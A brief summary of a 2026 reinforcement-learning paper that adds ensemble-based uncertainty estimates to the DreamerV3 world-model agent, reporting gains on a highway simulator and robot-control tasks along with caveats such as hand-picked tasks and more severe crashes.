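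*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a poor world model produces a poor policy, which collects poor data for the next version of the model. The method measures uncertainty by how much an ensemble disagrees, and uses it in two ways. It adds a reward bonus for uncertain states, so the agent seeks them out and collects data there. It also discards an imagined rollout if at least a quarter of its states are unusually uncertain for how far ahead they are predicted, so the policy doesn't learn from the least reliable predictions.

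Liu and colleagues added this to DreamerV3, a widely used agent that learns inside a world model. On a simulated highway, the average reward after 100,000 training steps rose from 375 to 476, and each half of the method helped on its own. On six robot-control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608, though they had picked tasks on which DreamerV3 had trouble learning from images. They don't prove that the process converges. On the highway, the improved agent also had a higher total number of severe crashes than DreamerV3, although it drove about 28% further.
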